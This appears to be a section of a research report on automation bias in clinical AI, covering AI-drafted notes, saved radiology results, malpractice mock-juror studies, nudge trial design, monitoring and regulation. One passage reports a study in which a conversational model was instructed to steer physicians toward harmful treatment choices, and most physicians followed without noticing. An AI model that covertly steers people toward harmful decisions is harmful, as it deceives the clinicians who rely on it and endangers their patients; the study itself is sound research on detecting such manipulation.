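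Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy, which had no meaningful effect. Participants with less favourable views of AI were more accurate because they caught more wrong figures, but they also rejected more correct ones, an error that would be more serious in a clinic.

For most AI advice, accepting and rejecting should take the same number of clicks, with neither button selected in advance. If the hospital needs to know what the physician chose instead, the software can ask after the rejection takes effect. None of these experiments tested a preselected "accept" button on physicians, but the prescribing studies suggest that preselecting it would be risky for any advice the hospital wants physicians to check.

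### Drafts that physicians send and sign

Many physicians now receive drafts written by AI, such as replies to patients' messages, summaries of hospital stays, and notes from AI scribes. If a physician sends or signs a draft without changing it, the AI's text becomes the physician's own.

In an experiment published in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. According to epocrates, physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. These figures imply that they edited between a fifth and a third of the erroneous drafts but left the error in. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

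But physicians don't always use what the software gives them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in other real-world pilots, and clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts before sending them. The drafts also tended to be longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves.

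The two sets of findings are consistent if physicians are drawn to a draft only when using it takes less work than replacing it. A rambling reply with the wrong tone is easy to discard. As the drafts improve, physicians will have less reason to rewrite them and will probably read them less closely, so the number of errors that reach patients may not fall even if the drafts contain fewer.

*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a similar result from a pilot of hospital summaries for 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of those written by physicians, but the senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated ones. Residents may have edited less because the text was polished, or because it wasn't their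 own.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and evaluated 356 of them for errors. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 94.7% of the evaluated notes were free of serious errors and that physicians signed nearly 15% of all notes in the pilot without any edits. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the evaluated sample, about 60 unedited notes with a serious error went into the record. The true number could be lower, since physicians presumably edited some notes because they had spotted a mistake.

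The number of edits physicians make is a poor measure of how well they check AI output. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes and patient messages written by an AI that had carried out the initial consultation. They often edited the notes, mostly to shorten them. An independent panel compared the edited and unedited notes and found that the edits had not significantly improved the diagnoses or treatment plans.

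Careful review can remove many errors from draft notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. LLM errors may be harder to catch because they usually read smoothly, whereas speech-recognition errors often produce a word that makes no sense in its sentence. *For the record* also reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI scribes in real use have measured time and workload, not whether clinicians catch the errors.

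#### What the draft leaves out

Physicians who write a note from memory have to recall what the patient told them. When they review a finished note, they may not notice that an allergy is missing, because every sentence on the page may be true. Published audits differ on what share of errors are omissions. *One note in three* found 23.1% in its sample of AI scribes' notes, while other audits found between 54% and 86%.

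People find omissions hard to spot even with the source beside them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a detection rate of 50.4% for clinicians who had the source. The figure comes from *CARE* (2026), in which only three clinicians, all among the paper's authors, compared AI summaries with the original text and highlighted important sentences that the summaries had left out. When software flagged possible omissions, all three covered more of the real ones and also found more by themselves.

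An LLM asked to score a whole note is also bad at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested a better method. The software first lists the facts from the transcript alone, then checks the note for each one and flags the note if a critical fact is missing. This method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. If one note in ten had an omission, the method would flag about 49 of 1,000 notes, half of them correctly, and miss 75 notes with omissions.

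Such a list could be useful as a default panel beside the draft, headed "mentioned in the consultation but not in this note". The physician would see the missing fact itself and could judge it quickly. An empty panel would be misleading for the same reason as a green light.

Another option is to leave a few important fields blank while the AI fills in the rest. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports on an emergency department that removed the pre-filled quantity for its most prescribed opioid, so that physicians had to enter a number. The number of tablets per prescription fell by about 15%. The study compared four months before the change with four months after it at a single hospital, so something else may have contributed. Still, the drop suggests that physicians had been accepting a number they wouldn't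 have chosen. An AI-written note could likewise leave new drug doses and changes to the allergy list for the physician to enter, because errors there do the most harm and each entry takes only seconds.

### Telling radiologists that the AI's result will be saved

Software also has default settings for which records it saves. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested whether radiologists follow an AI more closely when they expect its result to stay on file. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

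The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared on each image, and the experimenter also read it aloud. The researchers had chosen these results themselves and made 12 of the 90 wrong, labeling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The results were the same in all three sessions, but the researchers presented each session as a test of a different AI program. In one session they told the radiologists that the AI's results would be saved, and in another that they would be deleted. In the last session they again said the results would be saved, and a box appeared around the suspicious area on every image labeled abnormal.

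This table shows the errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong results.

| Session | Missed cancers, when the AI's result was "Normal" | Unneeded CT scans, when it was "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result saved, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result saved, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong results themselves had by far the largest effect. Promising to delete them reduced the damage by only about a fifth for missed cancers and a sixth for unneeded scans. The difference in unneeded scans (80.5% vs. 86.0%) was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the difference in missed cancers was not (p = 0.13).

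The study was very small. The researchers excluded one radiologist who saw through the cover story, which left five people reading four missed cancers and eight false alarms per session. The effect of deletion was therefore about one reading out of 20 for the cancers and two out of 40 for the false alarms. All six radiologists are authors of the paper, although they learned its real purpose only after the last session. They knew no patient could sue them, so the threat of a saved record may have felt weaker than in a hospital.

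The box seemed to help more, reducing missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04), which is odd because the software drew no box on those four images. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other images saved effort and left more attention for the rest. Practice is a simpler possible explanation, since the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time. In the larger experiment with 220 physicians described earlier, a box did not protect against wrong advice.

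### How jurors judge a physician who overrules the AI

The radiologists' worry about a saved disagreement would be reasonable if jurors held it against them. Bernstein and other colleagues tested this in *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims*, published in Nature Health in 2026. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 282 adults read online about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. The patient had a CT scan to rule out a bleed in the brain before receiving a drug that dissolves clots. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The drug made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage.

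Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's flag already visible. The rest read that the radiologist had looked at it first without the AI, then again with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. In the first group, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second. The difference, calculated from these counts, is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33.

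The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants were judging how the radiologist had worked. A first reading without the AI may have looked like extra care. It may also have made the mistake seem more honest, since the radiologist had found no bleed before the AI gave a result. According to AJMC, participants sided with the patient about as often after a double reading as in scenarios without AI.

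Unlike jurors, the participants read a short story online, heard no expert witnesses and didn't discuss the case with anyone. The experiment also covered only one kind of mistake, and it is unknown whether a double reading would protect a radiologist if the AI had also missed the bleed.

#### Agreement as protection

A larger experiment suggests that agreeing with an AI offers some protection even when the patient comes to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Germany is a useful comparison because its courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American juries decide between experts hired by each side.

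All participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed her in every version. They then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose she received.

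| Dose given | Physician's response to the AI | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted its advice | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected its advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted its advice | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected its advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

All three groups rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Among American adults, the gap was about 0.4 points for each dose. The gap was statistically significant only for the nonstandard dose among German physicians, and only for the standard dose among German adults. The American results repeat those of an earlier experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

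Tacconelli and colleagues take this as good news because it suggests that fear of lawsuits need not stop physicians from using AI. The same finding is a problem for a hospital that wants physicians to question the AI, because a physician who rejects the advice and turns out to be wrong looks worse than one who gave the same treatment on the AI's advice. But the effect is small, and every average was above the middle of the scale, so people didn't regard overruling the AI as unreasonable in itself.

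Lawsuits also follow only from bad outcomes. Suppose a radiologist overrules 50 flags in a year and is right about 49 of them. Nobody will ask about those 49, but a lawyer in the other case can show that the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist dismissed it. The radiologist is therefore safest ordering another scan whenever the AI raises a flag, while patients bear the radiation, cost and worry of unneeded scans. This could explain why Bernstein and colleagues found that saved results significantly affected false alarms but not missed cancers, though the study was too small to be conclusive.

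Fear of lawsuits is common. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which over 52% named a possible lawsuit as a source of stress. A nudge to verify prompts these physicians to do what they think a court will punish, so the hospital's rules about records may undo the nudge's effect.

### Whether to save disagreements

The case for deleting the AI's result is that physicians would judge more freely if they could dismiss a false alarm without creating evidence against themselves. Patients would then have fewer unneeded scans. Deletion would also treat the result more like a colleague's passing remark, which rarely enters the record. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions instead keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images.

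The case against deleting the AI's results seems stronger than the case for it. The benefit in the pilot was only a reading or two. A hospital that deletes the results can't work out afterwards whether a harmful decision came from the AI, the physician or both, or audit how often physicians accept wrong advice. A patient injured by a missed bleed also has a reasonable claim to know that the software had flagged it. If jurors learned that the hospital deleted such flags on purpose, they might well think worse of everyone involved.

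Deleting the flags would also destroy some of the physician's best evidence. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that people who knew an AI's error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. He suspects that people otherwise assume AI is more accurate than it is. A radiologist who can show that most of the AI's flags at that hospital are false alarms has a good explanation for dismissing one, but the hospital can calculate the false alarm rate only if it has kept the flags.

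The mock-juror study is likewise a reason to keep more information. A saved first reading, with the time, proves that the radiologist examined the scan before seeing the AI's result. Bernstein notes that reading twice takes longer, and each practice has to weigh that against the legal benefit. Trials in which physicians read first gave mixed results on whether this order also improves diagnosis.

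A saved first answer can also hurt the physician. Suppose a radiologist records a bleed, sees that the AI found nothing, and changes the report to normal. If the bleed was real, the record shows that the radiologist had the right answer and gave it up. Physicians who understand this may refuse to revise their first answers even when the AI is right, and the hospital would lose much of the AI's benefit.

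*A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* reports that there are no established standards for recording how an AI-assisted note was produced and that, going by precedent, the clinician is responsible for the final text. If the software discards the draft once the physician signs, nobody can tell which sentences the AI wrote.

A reasonable default is to save the AI's output, the physician's first answer if there was one, and the final decision, in the same way for every case. The record will then include both agreements and disagreements, including the times the physician was right to overrule the AI. The routine report doesn't need a line such as "radiologist overrode AI", which singles out disagreement and invites blame. The hospital can keep the full history in a separate log for safety reviews, but it should get legal advice before promising staff that a court will never see the log.

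Physicians should know what the software saves and who can read it. They should also be able to add a short reason, such as "dense area unchanged since last year's scan", when they overrule a serious warning. The note takes a few seconds to write, and years later it may be the only evidence that the physician looked at the area.

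## Testing a nudge before release and monitoring it in use

A hospital that saves the AI's output, the physician's first answer and the final decision has much of the data it needs to judge a nudge, but it also needs something to compare those records with. The first comparison should come before the nudge affects patient care, because a prompt that works in a one-hour experiment may do nothing, or do harm, after six months on a ward.

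### A fair test

The test should use mistakes the AI really made. A hospital can run the AI on old cases with known outcomes, then mix the wrong answers with right ones in the proportion its staff will see in practice. The model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave good advice overall but did worse in complex cases, so the researchers tested its imperfect advice on physicians and analysed 228 complete responses.

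Someone has to decide which answers are right before the test begins, which is difficult in complicated cases. Without AI advice, the physicians in the sepsis experiment chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of 225 decisions. Together, they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 options. Low accuracy without AI advice also limits what a nudge can achieve, because physicians who reject wrong advice fall back on their own judgement.

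*First, do NOHARM* offers a way to grade such cases. A panel of 29 physicians rated the benefit and harm of each possible action, producing 12,747 ratings across 100 real consultations and 1,000 altered versions of them. A hospital can use ratings like these to weight errors by the harm they do.

Testers should score physicians' responses to right and wrong advice separately. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians resisted wrong advice less often when a source seemed to support it, but supporting sources also made them switch to right advice more often (77% of the time instead of 34%). A single accuracy figure would have combined these opposite effects.

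The comparison group should get the same AI advice and additional information as the nudge group, but without the nudge. If the nudge is a traffic light, for example, the comparison group should see its ratings in plain text. Another group should work without AI.

The software should time each case from opening to final decision, and the hospital should count work that the nudge causes later, such as extra scans and phone calls. The test should also run over several sessions spread across weeks, because people may stop noticing a prompt they see every day. If the nudge works half as well in the last session as in the first, the last result is the better forecast of its effect in routine use. The Pakistani group's trials each used a single session of about 75 minutes, so they couldn't show such a decline.

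### How many physicians the test needs

Suppose a hospital hopes its nudge will lower acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 30% but fears it will also lower acceptance of right advice from 90% to 86%, as in the earlier net-effect example. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, a physician who works through 40 cases sees 4 wrong suggestions and 36 right ones.

If every decision were independent, the standard formula would give the number needed in each group:

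decisions per group = 7.84 × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] ÷ (a₁ − a₂)²

Here a₁ and a₂ are the acceptance rates without and with the nudge. With the factor 7.84, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The hospital would need 91 decisions per group for wrong advice and 1,031 for right advice.

But one physician's decisions are not independent, because some physicians accept nearly everything and others are sceptical throughout. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of decisions by

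1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of decisions per physician and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same physician. This example assumes that ρ is 0.2, and a hospital should estimate its own value in a pilot. The multiplier is then 1.6 for the 4 wrong suggestions and 8 for the 36 right ones.

| Design | Physicians needed to detect the change for wrong advice | Physicians needed to detect the change for right advice |
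|---|---|---|
| Two groups, ignoring the correlation | 46 | 58 |
| Two groups, allowing for the correlation | 74 | 460 |
| Each physician does half the cases with the nudge and half without | 37 | 46 |

A two-group trial with 74 physicians could therefore show that the nudge stops errors, but not whether it is worth having. If the trial found a four-point fall in acceptance of correct advice, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 3. In the earlier example, one extra point was enough to make the nudge harmful. The traffic-light trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had 72 physicians.

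Giving each physician more cases adds little information. If ρ is 0.2, 36 decisions by one physician provide as much information as 4.5 independent decisions, and adding more cases could not raise that number above 5.

A test needs far fewer physicians if each one works both with and without the nudge, because a physician's general willingness to accept advice affects both halves and cancels out. The figures in the last row assume that the nudge changes every physician's behaviour by the same amount and that its effect stops when it is removed, but neither is quite true. Physicians who have just seen twenty warnings may stay wary in the next twenty cases, which would make the nudge look weaker than it is. Half the physicians should start without the nudge, and all of them should wait some weeks before switching. This design doesn't suit a lesson, because physicians can't unlearn it before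 the half without it.

Recruiting even 46 physicians would be difficult. At the pace of the Pakistani trials, each would need more than eight hours to complete 40 cases. Gaube and colleagues used only eight X-rays so that enough physicians would finish. Including more wrong advice would save time, but physicians who see many errors may become more careful than they would be at work.

Different physicians should also see different errors. If everyone sees the same four, the trial may show only that the nudge works on those four. The analysis also has to account for the grouping of answers by physician. For example, Chanda and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their reliance scores by repeatedly resampling physicians, keeping each physician's answers together, instead of resampling single answers.

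### Why physicians' own impressions are not enough

Physicians' own answers about whether they trust the AI and whether the nudge helps may be unreliable, though collecting them would be much cheaper than testing the nudge. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians could see evidence against an AI dozens of times and still believe the AI.

In the first online experiment, 105 physicians each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians learned each patient's outcome right after deciding. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered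 with or without it.

| Experiment | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Physicians' rating of the drug (0 to 100) | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1: drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2: drug is useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2: drug is useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians in the first experiment also rated the reliability of the AI's labels, at an average of 3.65 out of 5, where 3 was neutral. These ratings did not predict how often a physician gave the drug. A trust questionnaire would therefore have overstated the AI's reliability and failed to identify the physicians who relied on it most.

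The labels looked right only because physicians gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of those patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. To discover that the labels were meaningless, a physician had to compare the treated patients in each group. A hospital can make the same mistake with its own records. If physicians treat the patients an AI recommends for treatment, and the treatment works, those patients will do better even if the AI chose them at random.

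This explanation doesn't cover the second experiment, where patients were equally likely to recover whether or not physicians treated them. A typical physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, saw most of them recover, and had only six or seven untreated patients for comparison.

Vinas and colleagues point out that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. The physicians also didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. That could justify following the labels at first, but it doesn't explain why physicians rated a useless drug at 67.6 after treating so many patients.

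Physicians can also follow harmful advice without noticing anything odd. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians from 42 countries made decisions on real, anonymised cases in neurocritical care, their own field. Without knowing it, each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and the other towards harmful ones.

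| Outcome | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The percentages come from 2,485 decisions the researchers had targeted. Hudes gives the rates of harmful decisions more precisely, as 2.0% and 49.4%, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* Experience did not clearly protect physicians from making harmful decisions. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about that AI, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

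An AI instructed to mislead is a much harder test than one that makes ordinary mistakes, so 49% is not an estimate for a normal clinic. The study also had no group without AI. But the finding about reports applies directly to monitoring, because a hospital that waited for complaints would have heard nothing from three-quarters of the physicians whose decisions the AI had made dangerous.

Asking physicians for their opinions is useful for finding out whether a prompt is confusing, slow or badly timed, even if they don't know whether it has made them more accurate.

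### Why effects shrink at scale

A nudge that works in a small trial will probably have less effect in wider use. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two nudge units, teams that test nudges for US government agencies. The nudges in the journal trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, which covered about 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Small trials are more likely to show large effects by chance, and journals are more likely to publish trials with large effects.

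These nudges were mostly aimed at the public, such as letters and emails about government services, so the ratio of six to one doesn't carry over to hospital software. But the selection problem still applies. If a hospital pilots five prompts in one clinic each and adopts the one with the best result, that prompt will usually have a smaller effect in wider use than it had in its pilot, even if all five pilots were run honestly.

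A nudge at NYU Langone showed promise in a pilot but later had no detectable effect. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes six tools in the record software, none of which used AI. The tools encouraged clinicians to treat diabetes less aggressively in patients aged 75 or over, for whom low blood sugar can be dangerous. One was an alert that appeared when a clinician ordered or refilled a diabetes drug outside the guideline.

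In the two-clinic pilot, the share of patients whose treatment followed the guideline rose by about 5.1 percentage points. The hospital group then ran a randomised trial across its primary care clinics from March 2020 to September 2021, adding monthly emails that compared clinicians with their peers. The trial found no significant difference from usual care after 6, 12 or 18 months.

Between 2016 and 2023, the alert appeared 66,634 times in 39,654 encounters, and clinicians acted through it in only 54 of them. This count leaves out clinicians who closed the alert and changed the prescription later. Clinicians could also type a comment, and 764 comments partly explain the failure.

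| Reason for not following the alert | Comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the advice, for instance because the patient was doing well | 308 |
| Wrong person or wrong moment | 203 |
| Patient didn't want the change | 69 |

In most comments about an alert reaching the wrong person or coming at the wrong time, clinicians wrote that another clinician managed the patient's diabetes or that they were waiting for a laboratory result. One clinician who disagreed wrote, "look at his glucose; these prompts are silly". The odds that a clinician acted on an alert fell by about half with each additional alert in the same encounter. This is consistent with alert fatigue, though encounters with many alerts may differ in other ways.

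Several things could explain why the pilot's gain vanished. Clinicians at the two pilot clinics had helped refine the tools in group interviews, so they may have understood and liked them better than colleagues elsewhere did. The trial also began as the COVID-19 pandemic reached New York. The pilot result may also have been due to chance.

A nudge to verify AI advice could fail for the same reasons. A prompt to check a drug dose is useless to a surgeon if the patient's kidney specialist sets the dose, or if the prompt appears before the kidney result has arrived. Before the trial, a hospital can find such problems by showing the prompt to a few clinicians in each department, including departments that did not help design it.

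### Monitoring in use

The most reliable way to monitor a nudge is to keep a small, randomly chosen group without it, much as Penda Health did in Kenya. If error rates fall equally in both groups, the hospital will know that the nudge wasn't the reason. Where withholding a safety prompt would be unacceptable, the hospital can introduce it one department at a time, in random order.

Most hospitals will also want signals that the software collects by itself. Each of them can mislead.

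| Measure | Warning sign | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advice accepted | It exceeds the AI's accuracy in the latest audit | The AI has improved since the audit |
| Time from display to acceptance | It is too short to read the advice | The physician had already reached the same conclusion |
| Edits to drafts | They fall to almost none | The drafts have improved |
| Reasons for overriding the AI | The same phrase appears every time | The AI keeps making the same mistake |
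| Time before closing the prompt | Nearly everyone closes it within a second | The prompt appears at the wrong moment |

The acceptance rate is more useful alongside an estimate of the AI's accuracy. Suppose an audit finds that 90% of an AI's suggestions are right, and physicians accept 97% of all its suggestions. Of every 97 suggestions they accept, at most 90 can be right, so they must be accepting at least 7 of every 10 wrong ones. An acceptance rate of 90% would be much less informative, since physicians might be rejecting every wrong suggestion or hardly any.

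The audit should cover a random sample of accepted advice as well as the cases where physicians and the AI disagreed. Reviewers should judge each case before seeing the AI's advice, or its answer may sway them too. The sample also has to be large, because even if reviewers find no serious error in 300 accepted suggestions, the true rate could still be about 1%.

Written comments help explain problems but are a poor way to count them. In a study by Viswanadham and colleagues, clinicians commented on only 1.2% of alerts. They were less likely to comment on alerts about women, and much less likely when the patient lived in a socially vulnerable area. A hospital that relied on comments would therefore get too little feedback about some of the patients who most need a careful check.

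A new version of the AI makes earlier results out of date. It may be more accurate, which lowers the benefit of the nudge, or it may make kinds of errors that the nudge doesn't help physicians catch. The hospital should repeat at least the accuracy audit and a short version of the test before it installs an update. It should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the nudge, such as a set number of delayed treatments.

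### Planted test cases

Airports check more directly whether screeners are paying attention. Their software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener responds, the software reveals that the weapon was a test, and the airport records whether the screener caught it. Real weapons are so rare that an airport could otherwise learn little about how many its staff miss.

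A hospital could likewise insert wrong AI advice and count how often physicians reject it. This would measure automation bias far better than acceptance rates do, because the hospital would know the advice was wrong. But unlike a fake gun that a screener misses in a suitcase, wrong advice that a physician misses could cause harm, because the physician may give a patient the wrong dose.

Software could block the order and reveal the test as soon as the physician accepts the advice, but by then the physician may already have told the patient, phoned a nurse or copied the dose into another system. Testing for omission errors is worse, because the software would have to hide a real warning, such as the mark on a suspected cancer, and the hospital would knowingly withhold useful information about a patient.

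Keeping planted errors away from current patients is safer. A radiologist's worklist could contain a few old scans with known diagnoses and altered AI marks, provided the radiologist's reports on them can't enter anyone's record. For prescribing, physicians could review fictional patients in a separate training system for ten minutes a month. They would know it was a test and would probably be more careful than usual, so the results would show their best performance. Gaube and colleagues propose using a similar set of chosen cases to show physicians the AI's strengths and weaknesses before they start using it.

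Testing physicians even on old scans takes time from current patients, and physicians who know that some advice is fake may start to doubt advice that is right. The hospital should therefore use few tests, tell physicians that the programme exists and explain each error immediately afterwards. It should also consult its research ethics committee first and have someone outside the project watch for harm.

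The results are precise enough to assess a department but not an individual physician. Suppose 20 physicians each get five tests a month and catch 60% of the errors. With the same correlation as before, the department's monthly rate would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, so a large drop would still be noticeable. But a physician who truly catches 60% of errors will catch two or fewer out of five in nearly a third of months. Disciplining physicians for their individual results would mostly punish bad luck and encourage them to warn one another about the tests.

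### What the rules ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it. BMJ Future Health (2026) argues that this approach rests on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems.

#### United States

US rules for decision-support software depend on whether it counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals falls outside that definition and so doesn't need to meet device requirements. FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January.

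Software falls outside the definition only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, which excludes the AI used in mammography. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

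FDA considers automation bias when applying the last of these conditions. It reasons that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because there isn't enough time to consider other information. FDA therefore does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the condition, and adding a prompt to verify would not give the physician more time.

For other software, FDA recommends that developers tell physicians how they validated it, which patient data it used, and which data were missing or unexpected. They should put the most relevant information first to avoid overload. Developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to check whether their design works. This guidance is not legally binding, and FDA doesn't ask these developers to show that physicians catch wrong recommendations.

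Lawyers have criticised the guidance as vague and poorly supported. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA left open which decisions count as time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), which discusses the 6 January version, objects that FDA cited only one aerospace article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The objection to the citation is fair, but other evidence supports the concern much better, including the trials on physicians described above.

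#### European Union

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and says those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is modest, and awareness did little to help the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026 and now in force, changed the timetable. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, lawmakers considered moving medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime but kept them in it, and the existing device rules also apply.

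| Type of system | Earlier start date for high-risk duties | Start date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone high-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The delay gives the EU time to write technical standards, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. How strictly Article 14 treats automation bias may depend on those standards. They could require a test in which the AI gives wrong advice, or only a paragraph about automation bias in the user manual.

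The EU AI Act already requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). A class on automation bias could help a hospital meet this requirement, but physicians in the 2025 Pakistani trial remained vulnerable to deliberately inserted errors despite training.
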